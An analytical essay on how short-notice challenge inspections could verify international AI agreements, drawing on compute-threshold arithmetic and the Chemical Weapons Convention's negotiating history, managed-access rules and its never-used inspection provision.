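# Challenge Inspections of Suspected AI Facilities at Short Notice

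## What a challenge inspection is and what it would look for at an AI site

In a challenge inspection, one party to an arms-control agreement demands a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects another party of cheating. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no state has ever used it. Treaties on missiles and conventional forces also provide for short-notice inspections. More recently, the idea has appeared in proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and finds challenge inspections in six.

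For AI, the suspected site would usually be a data center, a building full of networked computers. Suppose a government has joined an agreement that limits the training of AI models. Its satellites photograph a building of some 2,000 square meters in another member state, with a row of tall cooling towers beside it. The building draws a steady 10 megawatts of electricity day and night, and it is not on any list of data centers. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, it could house about 10,000 H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). The cooling towers are a good clue, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. The electricity use is weak evidence because cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and ordinary data centers also draw that much around the clock.

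The government has observed a building only from the outside and does not know whether it contains AI chips or, if it does, what they have been computing. The government can keep watching, ask the other state for an explanation, accuse that state publicly, or demand entry.

This is the easy case, because a careful violator would hide the cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the seabed as a hiding place and concludes that a violator would more likely build underground or inside what looks like an ordinary industrial plant. In either case, the rival government would be asking to enter a place that officially has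 nothing to do with AI.

Routine inspections are scheduled or randomly chosen visits to sites that their owners have declared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives a modest example, in which inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. Such inspections may deter cheating at declared sites, but they would not reach a site that a state left off its declaration.

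States also monitor each other without permission through national technical means, which are their own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing. These methods mostly cannot observe the inside of a building. A thermal image of a roof gives an idea of how much heat the machines inside produce, and so of how many there are. An intercepted message might reveal more, but intelligence services are reluctant to share intercepts with other governments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "national technical means" more broadly to include whistleblowers and customs records.

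A challenge inspection adds access to undeclared sites. It can also cover declared sites where someone suspects secret activity, since Wasil and colleagues define it by the short notice and the suspicion. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, rank inspections for undeclared clusters among the supplementary methods. They point out that other methods must first find the site, and that those methods struggle with well-hidden buildings and with training spread over many small clusters. They are right about finding sites but understate the value of the inspection that follows. Satellite images alone leave the remaining parties with one state's claim against another's, while a report from a team that has been inside gives them something to judge.

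### The steps any system must settle

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention that deals with suspected cheating, allows any party to demand a challenge inspection of any facility or location on another party's territory. The party making the demand, called the requesting state, must supply the information behind its concern. The party whose territory is visited is called the inspected state.

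An inspection can go ahead unless a council votes to stop it (a blocking vote), or only if the council votes to permit it (an approving vote). The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a blocking vote. To stop an inspection, three quarters of all the members of its Executive Council must vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request, and neither the requesting nor the inspected state takes part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposes treaty text with an approving vote. The choice matters most when the inspected state sits on the council.

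The notice period starts when the inspected state is told of the inspection and ends when the inspectors arrive in the country. Article IX sets it at no less than 12 hours. Inspectors must arrive at a point of entry, a designated airport or port that is still some distance from the building, so counting only the notice period can make inspections look faster than they are. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, but this would not cover hidden sites.

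The two sides need to agree on a perimeter, the boundary around the area to be inspected. They also need rules for exit monitoring, which means watching, recording or searching whatever leaves the site before the inspectors get in. Without exit monitoring, the inspected state can use the delay for sanitization, the removal or destruction of evidence. Inspectors rarely get unrestricted access once inside. Managed access is entry under negotiated limits, such as covering equipment or inspecting only a sample of rooms, that protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion. Article IX requires the inspected state to provide access to establish the relevant facts, but allows it to take measures to protect sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the treaty.

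After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors report their factual findings and assess how much access and cooperation they received. The assessment matters because a state may refuse access. Article IX obliges the state to grant it but sets no fixed penalty for refusal; the Executive Council reviews the report and decides on measures. The council also considers whether the requesting state abused its right to an inspection and, if so, whether that state should bear some of the cost.

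### What an AI agreement might forbid

Scher and colleagues aim to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, and their draft is stricter than most. It is useful here because it describes three quite different things a state might do wrong.

One possible violation is keeping an undeclared cluster. Any set of connected or co-located AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power must be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would exceed that limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

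Another violation is a training run that is too large. A training run is the computation that produces or alters an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The draft forbids runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. For comparison, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list laxer proposals, one with a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> and two with a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup>.

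The ceiling decides what inspectors could hope to catch. Scher and colleagues assume that a chip does useful work at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which for an H100 comes to roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The time to reach a limit of *C* operations with *N* chips is then

*T* = *C* / (*N* × 10<sup>15</sup>) seconds.

For 10,000 chips and a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, that is 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. The same arithmetic with a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> gives times a thousand times longer:

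| H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

Under the lower ceiling, the suspected 10-megawatt building could finish a forbidden run in about the time it takes to assemble an inspection team. Inspectors would then be looking for traces of a finished run, so it would matter how long those traces last. Under the higher ceiling, the same building would need more than three years, and an inspection could interrupt the run halfway. But under that ceiling, the states worth worrying about are those with 100,000 chips or more.

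The remaining prohibition covers certain kinds of research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on more efficient training methods, training spread across sites in ways that escape monitoring, and better AI chips and ways of making them. A challenge inspection would have the least to inspect here, because an unusual line of research may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so there may be no suspicious building to name. The draft relies instead on interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations.

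### What is inside a data center

Inspectors checking for violations of the other two prohibitions would have plenty to see. The AI chips are in servers, which are mounted in racks. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use about 70 megawatts. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would draw closer to 150 megawatts, including the other server parts and the network.

The network is bulky because training splits one computation across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. One reference design for 8,192 chips uses 256 switches to connect the servers and another 36 to connect those switches to each other. Copper cables between racks reach only about 3 meters and the usual optical ones about 50, so the racks must stand close together. Power and cooling equipment takes up much of the rest of the site and is the part satellites can pick out.

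A large cluster also needs people to maintain it. Teague and colleagues cite the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians had to reseat cables and swap parts, and this kind of work leaves spare parts, repair records and potential witnesses.

Interruptions also make storage important. An AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. Operators save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run so that they can resume after a failure. The storage machines hold these checkpoints along with the training data, the code and whatever logs the operator keeps. They are probably the most informative part of the building for anyone who wants to know what happened there, although they are the least impressive to look at. They are also much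 easier to carry away than the chips. Baker and colleagues give the small physical footprint of stored data and algorithms as a reason to build verification around computing power instead.

Scher and colleagues are surely right that anyone who gets inside a large data center will recognize it at once. They even imagine inspecting all aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to make sure that none has secretly become a data center. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors then compare the chips' identifying numbers with declared inventories, add up the site's computing power, look for signs of tampering, and read activity logs and records of training.

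Much of that list applies only to declared sites. An undeclared site has no inventory to compare and no logs designed for inspectors. The identifying numbers could still help, because a chip that is missing from every register, or that should be in a declared facility elsewhere, is itself evidence.

### Why finding the chips may not be enough

Inspection is hard because forbidden and permitted work run on the same machines. Most proposals would still allow data centers to use AI chips for inference, which means answering users' questions with finished models, and for training below the limit. Baker and colleagues write of a "large leap" from locating a data center to determining how its owner uses it. Seeing the machines in person gives an inspector only part of the evidence needed to determine that use.

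With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slow connections is an unlikely place for a large training run. Fast connections are much weaker evidence of a forbidden run, because permitted training needs them too. On the same 10,000 chips, a run of 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid, would take between five and six hours longer than a run of 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which it would allow with approval. Inspectors could not tell from the chips, cables or cooling which run had taken place.

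Inspectors need records to tell them apart. Wasil and colleagues think that inspections could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips keep activity logs, and they note that a violator might doctor the logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more demanding approach called compute accounting. The operator registers what its chips do, the verifier re-runs a sample of the registered work, and both check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This suits a declared data center that has kept accounts from the start, but the operator of a hidden one would have kept none, or false ones. Hardware-enabled verification (checks by devices on the chips, in the servers or on their network cables) might supply better records, but only where someone has already installed the devices.

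Scher and Thiergart also warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. A visit to any one of them would then reveal only a fraction of the chips and the work.

A ban on undeclared clusters avoids much of this problem because it makes possession the offense. If inspectors enter the building with the cooling towers and count 10,000 H100-equivalents, they have found more than 600 times the permitted number, and the inspected state is in breach whatever the chips were doing. Under an agreement that only limited training runs, the same count would not establish a breach. The ban does not help, however, when the suspicion is of secret work in a declared data center, where the chips are supposed to be. A chip count also would not show whether a forbidden model already exists, and a finished model's weights are a file that its owner can copy to another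 site long before anyone requests an inspection.

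## The Chemical Weapons Convention: from "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

A ban on chemical weapons raises much the same difficulty as a ban on large training runs, because forbidden and permitted work use similar equipment. Some ingredients of nerve agents also go into pesticides and plastics, and a weapons plant looks much like any other chemical plant. On 18 April 1984, US Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum of 40 countries in Geneva. The draft included an "open invitation" to inspectors, which became known as inspection "anytime, anywhere". The treaty that negotiators finished in 1992 covers more places than Bush offered, but inspectors may have to wait days to get into them.

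### The American offer of 1984

The original offer was narrower than "anytime, anywhere" suggests. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), Bush proposed short-notice inspections of military sites and of other facilities that a government owned or controlled. Under the rules behind Bush's proposal, as described in Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), the inspected state would get 48 hours' notice at these sites and could not refuse, but it could turn inspectors away anywhere else, including private factories. The drafters had in mind the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. They thought searches of government property would be reasonable, but they wanted private owners to keep their right to object.

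A requesting state would also have needed approval from a Fact-Finding Panel of five countries: the United States, the Soviet Union, another Western country, another socialist country and a neutral or non-aligned country. With two votes on each side, the fifth country would often have decided the vote. Delegations from every political group criticized the panel, mostly as discriminatory, and the finished treaty has no similar body.

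The offer was still radical. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless* (1999), points out that arms control had until then relied on national technical means, and that the superpowers had not yet held even routine inspections on each other's territory. President Reagan's secret directive approving the plan, the White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), justified it as a deterrent, since cheats would run a greater risk of exposure. But before any other government had responded, Reagan also ordered officials to look for ways to protect sensitive sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

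The Soviet news agency Tass objected that every Soviet chemical works belonged to the state and would be open to inspectors, while most American ones were private and would stay closed, as New Zealand's Press reported in *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984). The Soviet negotiator Viktor Issraelyan then called the draft a setback, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*. Tass's objection was reasonable, although the Soviet Union then wanted the right to refuse requested inspections at any site. In 1986 the United States partly met the objection by extending the mandatory rule to private facilities that supplied goods or services to their government.

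### Soviet acceptance and the "last word"

In 1986 Britain proposed a compromise under which an inspected state could, in exceptional cases, offer an alternative to full access. Delegations later discussed possible alternatives, such as entry to part of the site or samples from its surroundings. Then, in the second half of 1987, the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections at all facilities, which was more than Britain had asked for.

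That settled whether inspectors could come, but states still disagreed about what they could see. The remaining dispute, which Bernauer calls the "last word" problem, was over what should happen if the two sides could not agree on an alternative within a set time. Most Western and socialist countries wanted the inspection to go ahead with full access. China and India showed some support for letting the inspectors decide. Pakistan and some other non-aligned countries wanted to refer the matter to the Executive Council, which critics thought would delay the inspection or decide it on political grounds.

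Delegations from all groups also feared that a rival might demand an inspection to spy on them or embarrass them. They discussed annual quotas on inspections, and the Soviet Union suggested compensating states subjected to abusive ones. Bernauer reports that many observers expected the fear of a retaliatory inspection to restrain governments more than any formal rule.

The main American chemical trade association supported a ban but worried that inspectors would steal trade secrets. Carnahan, in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991), explains why the draft convention's safeguards might not reassure it. The new inspection organization could dismiss an inspector who stole secrets or withhold his salary, but it could not prosecute him, and a competitor could pay him more than he stood to lose. Countries might prosecute him in their own courts, but inspectors would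 have immunity for their official work, and waiving it too readily could make honest inspectors timid.

### The British practice inspections

Britain inspected its own sites to test how much a state could safely show. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes six practice inspections from the viewpoint of a technical adviser to the British delegation. In the early ones, the hosts granted access only little by little. Inspectors would argue for entry to a building, find it empty, and become more suspicious than before.

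At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts instead let the inspectors choose any 20% of the storage bunkers. The inspectors waited while staff covered the most sensitive features of the weapons inside, with checks on everyone leaving to make sure that nothing was removed. At a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and again let the inspectors choose up to 20%. They also covered equipment, but only objects too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. Even with a nuclear scientist on the team, the inspectors could not work out what the building was for.

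The British called this random selective access. Cooper argues that a free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them, because the hosts could not have predicted the choice. This is too strong. If inspectors visit 8 of 40 zones and *k* of the zones contain evidence, their chance of entering at least one of those is

*P* = 1 − C(40 − *k*, 8) / C(40, 8),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. The chance is 92% if ten zones contain evidence and 69% if five do, but only 20% if the evidence is all in one. Random selection is therefore good at finding something spread through a building, such as thousands of AI chips, and poor at finding a single room of storage machines.

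Cooper's advice on preparation is sounder. Before any inspection, the hosts should decide exactly which part of a missile, aircraft or room must stay hidden, and be ready to show the rest. With that limit settled, they need not dispute every request for access. Cooper adds that cooperating also serves the hosts' own interests, because satisfied inspectors leave sooner and so have less time to learn secrets.

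### The American retreat of 1991

By 1991 challenge inspection was the main remaining obstacle. In May President Bush gave up two other long-standing American positions: the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, and the right to keep 2% of the stockpile until every capable state had joined. But the United States became more protective on inspections, and proposed new rules together with Britain, Japan and Australia. *A Chemical Weapons Treaty* (Covington, 1991) explains these rules to American officers who might have to receive inspectors.

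Under this plan, the two sides could bargain for up to six and a half days over the site's boundary and access within it. The inspected state would have the final say on what the inspectors saw and would keep some right of refusal. If it closed part of the site, it would have to offer other evidence. France and Germany, which wanted more intrusive inspections, were the most vocal critics, while China and the non-aligned countries unexpectedly supported the plan.

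Covington, the senior chemical officer on the US Joint Staff, maintains that "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal" had always gone beyond what Washington intended. That is fair for private property but hard to reconcile with the 1984 draft, which allowed no refusal at government sites. A likelier explanation for the US retreat is that the offer had been hypothetical while the Soviets opposed it, and once they accepted, American bases would really have to open. The United States had made a similar retreat in the 1987 missile talks.

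### The timetable in the finished treaty

The final text is a compromise between these positions. Its detailed rules are in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a law-journal article, describes this explicit list of procedures and duties as the scheme's most significant feature.

No real inspection has tested the rules, but in 2002 a group of 28 experts from eight countries worked through a hypothetical one. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes it almost hour by hour. In the scenario, the United States suspects a fictional country of making chemical weapons at an undeclared industrial complex of about 50 buildings, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, sends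 30 people. The table counts hours from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry.

| Hour | What the treaty requires | In the 2002 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Before arrival | The council has 12 hours from the request to stop the inspection | Request at hour −33; too few votes to stop it |
| −12 at the latest | The inspected state learns the location | Hour −13 |
| 0 | Inspectors arrive and present their mandate | Four of the 30 arrive |
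| 12 | The inspected state must have started recording vehicles that leave | The host keeps its own logs and videotapes |
| 24 | The inspected state must have accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another | It proposes another at hour 16 |
| 36 | Inspectors must have reached the perimeter | They arrive nearby at hour 33 |
| 108 | Inspectors must have access inside | Hour 108 |
| 192 | The 84 hours of inspection end, if they began at hour 108 | Hour 192 |

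The request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also describe the suspected breach and the treaty provisions involved. The supporting information does not have to meet a set standard of proof, and Tucker's experts thought the requesting state could keep its intelligence sources secret. The requesting state can also withhold the exact location until the organization needs it for the 12-hour notice, which preserves some surprise.

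The Executive Council may block a request only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council had 41 members in 2002, so blocking a request took 31 votes. The threshold counts all members, not just those voting, so absences make a request harder to block. Preparations continue while the council deliberates, so this safeguard against abuse does not delay the inspection. It is much better than the 1984 panel, which had to approve every inspection at a government site.

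Exit monitoring is weaker. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land and need not start recording departures until 12 hours after they land, so for a full day nobody has to record what leaves. For up to another 24 hours, the only record may be the inspected state's own, which, according to Tucker, the OPCW considered worthless. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can film the exits, keep traffic logs and search departing vehicles under managed access, but they may not search people or departing private cars. During one trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a shift change, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums. That was sensible when looking for chemicals, but a private car could easily carry documents or a box of storage drives.

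Disputes over the perimeter can add further delay. If the inspected state rejects the requested perimeter, its alternative must contain the whole requested area, so it can only enlarge the site. The experts saw two motives for enlarging it. A larger perimeter keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they watch the exits, and it gives the state more places to hide things that staff have moved. If the sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the location, the alternative perimeter becomes final.

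Even early agreement on a perimeter may not get inspectors inside sooner. In the exercise, the host accepted a perimeter at hour 28 and then kept the inspectors outside until hour 108. The treaty requires access "as soon as possible" and makes 108 hours the outer limit, so the host's legal case looks weak. But the US Department of Defense regarded the full 108 hours as an absolute right, a reading Tucker calls controversial.

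Most declared sites have a faster timetable. Inspectors must reach the perimeter by hour 24, and the briefing and planning before they enter may take no more than three hours, so they could be inside by hour 27. The longest wait applies to undeclared sites, which are the main reason for challenge inspections.

### How managed access works

Once inspectors are inside, the inspected state must give them the greatest access it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may also take measures to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. If a private owner in the United States refuses entry, the government may have to get a criminal warrant, with a separate one for each owner who refuses.

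Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, limit inspectors to a sample of rooms, and restrict chemical analysis to testing whether listed substances are present. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion by other means. For example, it might lift part of the cover on a machine it has covered, or let inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway. This duty prevents a state from citing secrecy and offering nothing else. However, the state only has to try, and it can offer several alternatives that all leave the question open.

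The host in the exercise exploits this. It closes a laboratory, citing confidential government work, and offers access to 5 of its 15 rooms, chosen at random. On the way out, the team leader asks to see what seems to be a high-security area. The host refuses because the room was not among those selected. It also refuses samples from drums of apparent waste, offering treated wastewater instead, and insists on software that hides part of the results. The inspectors find no banned chemicals but leave with unanswered questions. The host then calls the request frivolous and demands compensation.

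Several of the experts objected to how the host used random selection. They said the method suits rows of similar storage bunkers, but in a varied building the inspectors should first walk past every room with the doors open and then choose five. John Walker, a British official who spoke at the workshop about his country's trials, went further, saying that no building is too sensitive for some form of access.

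The treaty's list of managed-access measures allows a state to cover its computers, log off its systems and turn off data displays, which would be a serious problem in an AI agreement. These are modest precautions at a chemical plant, where most of the evidence is in tanks, pipes and drains, but at a data center they could hide most of what inspectors came to examine. The chemical inspectors were also poorly prepared to examine computers, as the OPCW recruited no specialists in forensic computing in 2002.

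### What the concessions cost and bought

The 1984 draft provided for inspections of government sites after 48 hours' notice. Under the finished treaty, inspectors can wait 120 hours to enter an undeclared site, with 12 hours' notice followed by another 108 hours before entry. That is up to three days slower, but at private sites the treaty replaced an inspection that the state could refuse with one it must accept. The 108-hour limit is also two days shorter than the six and a half days of bargaining in the 1991 plan.

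It is harder to say how much the delay helped to win states' consent. The Heritage Foundation's critical brief, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives equal credit for speeding up the talks to the retreat from "any time, anywhere" and the American decision to give up chemical retaliation. Covington's account suggests that limits on access helped to win over China and the non-aligned countries. France and Germany would have accepted more intrusion, so some of the limits were there to satisfy Washington and its partners. The treaty did attract wide support. By 15 April 1997, two weeks before it took effect, 162 states had signed it and 74 had ratified it, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1997).

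The British trials showed that a prepared host could admit inspectors to a nuclear weapons site and still keep its secrets, but not that it needed four and a half days to get ready. They therefore support limiting what inspectors see, which is a separate concession from delaying their entry. The long delay mainly helps governments that have not prepared, or that need time to identify a site's owner, find a map or get a judge's approval.

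As soon as they arrive, chemical inspectors may take wipes and samples of air, soil and wastewater around the perimeter, so they can collect evidence while they wait for access. Soil samples would reveal little about a training run. At the rate given earlier, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete four consecutive runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP between the notice and hour 108.

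## Why no state has ever used the chemical convention's challenge inspection

In 1992, some observers expected governments to request at least three or four challenge inspections a year, according to Mathews in *The First Review Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). No state had requested one by 2019, according to Trapp's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, published that year. In February 2021, Masterson was still asking states to set a first precedent in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*. The provision still appears to be unused in late 2026. A secret request is unlikely because it would go to every member of the Executive Council, and Tucker's experts thought that anything discussed there would probably leak.

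Governments have accused each other of breaking the convention many times, but each time they responded in some way other than requesting a challenge inspection.

### The accusations and what followed

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of still making chemical weapons and of holding several thousand metric tons of agent. At the convention's first review conference, in 2003, the American delegation said that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and that it believed Iran had made some nerve agents. It also named Sudan as a concern. Iran denied this and accused the United States of breaching the convention through its own implementing law, as Asada recounts in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Neither Iran nor the United States demanded an inspection. Cuba had also accused the United States of violations at the American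 naval base at Guantánamo Bay but did not demand an inspection, although on Asada's reading the United States would have had to let the inspectors in.

The longest case is Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons, and a joint UN-OPCW mission oversaw their elimination. By 2014 there were reports of new attacks, mostly with chlorine, and doubts about whether Syria had declared everything. The OPCW's Director-General responded by setting up two teams with the Syrian government's consent. The Fact-Finding Mission established whether chemical weapons had been used, and the Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps in the declaration.

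Neither team could say who was responsible. A joint investigation with the United Nations identified attackers from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. In its first report, in April 2020, the OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. President Assad's government fell in December 2024 without ever facing a challenge inspection.

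Trapp reports that member states also never used a stronger power, which the Executive Council created in September 2013. The council instructed the OPCW to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian program, unless the Director-General thought the inspection unwarranted or consultations had settled the matter. The council could not vote to stop such a visit.

In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden argues that the United States should have demanded an inspection in April 2018. On 7 April a Syrian helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on an apartment building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at a research center at Barzah, near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017 and reported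 no violations of the convention, but Syria had more than five weeks' warning of the first visit, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have come with much less warning, and Greengarden points out that the governments could have given inspectors the coordinates they used to target the missiles.

This argument is persuasive about procedure. Greengarden counts twelve council members that had condemned Syria and supported the strikes, enough to defeat a vote to block an inspection. The argument is weaker on motive, because the three governments wanted to punish one attack and deter the next, not to find out more about Barzah. On the timetable of the 2002 workshop, an inspection would have taken more than nine days from request to finish, and it might have produced a third clean report.

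In March 2018 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Britain ran a criminal investigation, asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison, and demanded answers from Russia without following Article IX. British officials alluded to an undeclared part of Russia's weapons program but, according to Trapp, never formally raised it as a breach.

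The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a Novichok on a flight inside Russia in August 2020. OPCW tests identified the agent, and Russia denied responsibility. This time governments used Article IX, but only its milder part. In October 2021, 45 states sent Russia formal questions, which a member must answer within ten days. Russia replied with questions of its own to several Western governments, and no state demanded an inspection.

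The same has happened in the war in Ukraine. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and of using riot-control agents as a method of warfare, which the convention also forbids. Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical help. That November the organization reported that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a tear gas, but did not say who had used it.

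The accusation against Iran, unlike the others, did not follow an attack. The United States suspected a hidden stockpile, which is what challenge inspections are for, so Iran is the best case for studying why no state requests them. In Syria, Salisbury and Ukraine, someone had already used a chemical, so investigators had patients, soil and fragments to test and needed permission only from the government that controlled the scene. German doctors treated Navalny, so even his case produced samples outside Russia.

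### What a demand could cost the accuser

A government's reasons for demanding an inspection might reveal how it got its information. Tucker suspected that this risk kept the United States from demanding an inspection in Iran. The convention offers some protection. In the workshop's scenario, the Americans have three pieces of evidence: a pediatrician who met a worker from the plant, infrared images of unusual activity at night, and an intercepted telephone call between two managers about a shortage of ingredients. The inspectors' mandate mentions only a report by a US citizen and photographs, so the intercept stays secret.

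But the inspectors still need to know where to look. The experts suggested that the requesting state's observer could tell them more in confidence, but a government that doesn't trust the OPCW with its secrets may not want to do that either. Fear of exposing sources therefore fits the case of Iran fairly well, but it fits Syria badly, because victims had posted thousands of videos of attacks and the missile strikes had made public that Washington suspected Barzah, even if they did not show why.

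Asada puts more weight on the danger of a clean result. Inspectors may miss a violation, and the public may then take "not found" to mean "not there". The accuser would find it harder to justify sanctions or force, so it might prefer to leave the suspicion unresolved. American diplomats seem to have worried about this during the negotiations, when they strongly opposed letting the OPCW's governing bodies decide, after an inspection, whether a violation had occurred.

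Barzah is a partial test of this fear, because the clean reports came before the strikes. The strikes went ahead anyway, so a clean result does not completely prevent a government from acting. The reports did give critics a good argument, which Greengarden also uses. Greengarden answers that a state can ask again, since the convention sets no limit on requests. That is legally correct, but each failure would make the next request harder to defend. The 2002 experts advised the requesting state to say from the start that it wanted to clarify a concern and did not expect to catch anyone red-handed. They thought inspectors could realistically hope for a "whiff of cordite" at most.

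Fear of retaliation is another reason. The United States created a problem for itself with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give. If Iran had answered an American demand for an inspection with one of its own, Washington might have had to choose between opening a sensitive site and openly breaking the treaty. Iran's countercharge in 2003 and Russia's counter-questions in 2021 make the fear look reasonable.

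Greengarden proposes that several states request an inspection together, so that none of them is an obvious target, and expects the council to reject a purely vindictive request made in reply. The joint request is a good idea, but the rejection is doubtful because blocking a request takes three quarters of the whole council. Even the 2018 vote on identifying attackers, which was a clear victory, had the support of only 54% of the 152 states attending.

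Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why no state has demanded a challenge inspection. Britain had practiced receiving inspectors at nuclear weapons sites and was among the most vocal supporters of regular challenge inspections, yet it did not demand one after the Salisbury poisoning. Most of the convention's 193 members have far fewer military secrets than Britain or the United States, and none of them has demanded one either.

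### What a demand could achieve

A suspected state's powerful allies can do little to stop an inspection, but they can help more afterwards. Syria's allies would probably have lost a vote to block an inspection, and the special 2013 power did not allow such a vote. But the council needs two thirds of its members, or 28 votes, to act on a report, so 14 members can prevent action by withholding their votes. In the UN Security Council, one permanent member can veto sanctions or force. A government might well decide that an embarrassing inspection was not worth demanding if it expected no action to follow.

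The Syrian case supports this explanation, since Russia repeatedly protected Syria at the UN, though the votes of 2018 and 2021 showed that this protection had limits. The difficulty was greater in the Salisbury, Navalny and Ukrainian cases, because Russia was itself the suspect and holds a veto. The Iranian case in 2000 fits less well. The United States kept accusing Iran publicly with no prospect of Security Council action, so it evidently saw some use in the accusations alone.

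The suspect can also refuse entry. The 2002 experts thought a violator with filled munitions in the building would almost certainly refuse, because discovery would be worse for it. Syria's later conduct gives some support to this view. In July 2020 the Executive Council ordered inspections at two sites connected with the attacks of March 2017, and Masterson reports that Syria had still not given access by February 2021.

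After actual attacks, states had less confrontational alternatives, which explains much of why they did not request challenge inspections. Fact-finding missions and laboratory tests could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon without one state formally accusing another. Trapp says states also feared that a badly executed formal investigation would damage the convention's own procedures. The improvised missions were a reasonable choice in 2014, when the OPCW still needed Syrian cooperation to finish destroying the declared stockpile.

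They were more difficult than they looked, though, because no treaty text set their rules or standards of proof. The OPCW had to negotiate terms with Syria, and Syria and Russia then attacked the methods and findings. This explanation also doesn't work for Iran, where there was no attack to study and public accusation settled nothing.

### Disuse and deterrence

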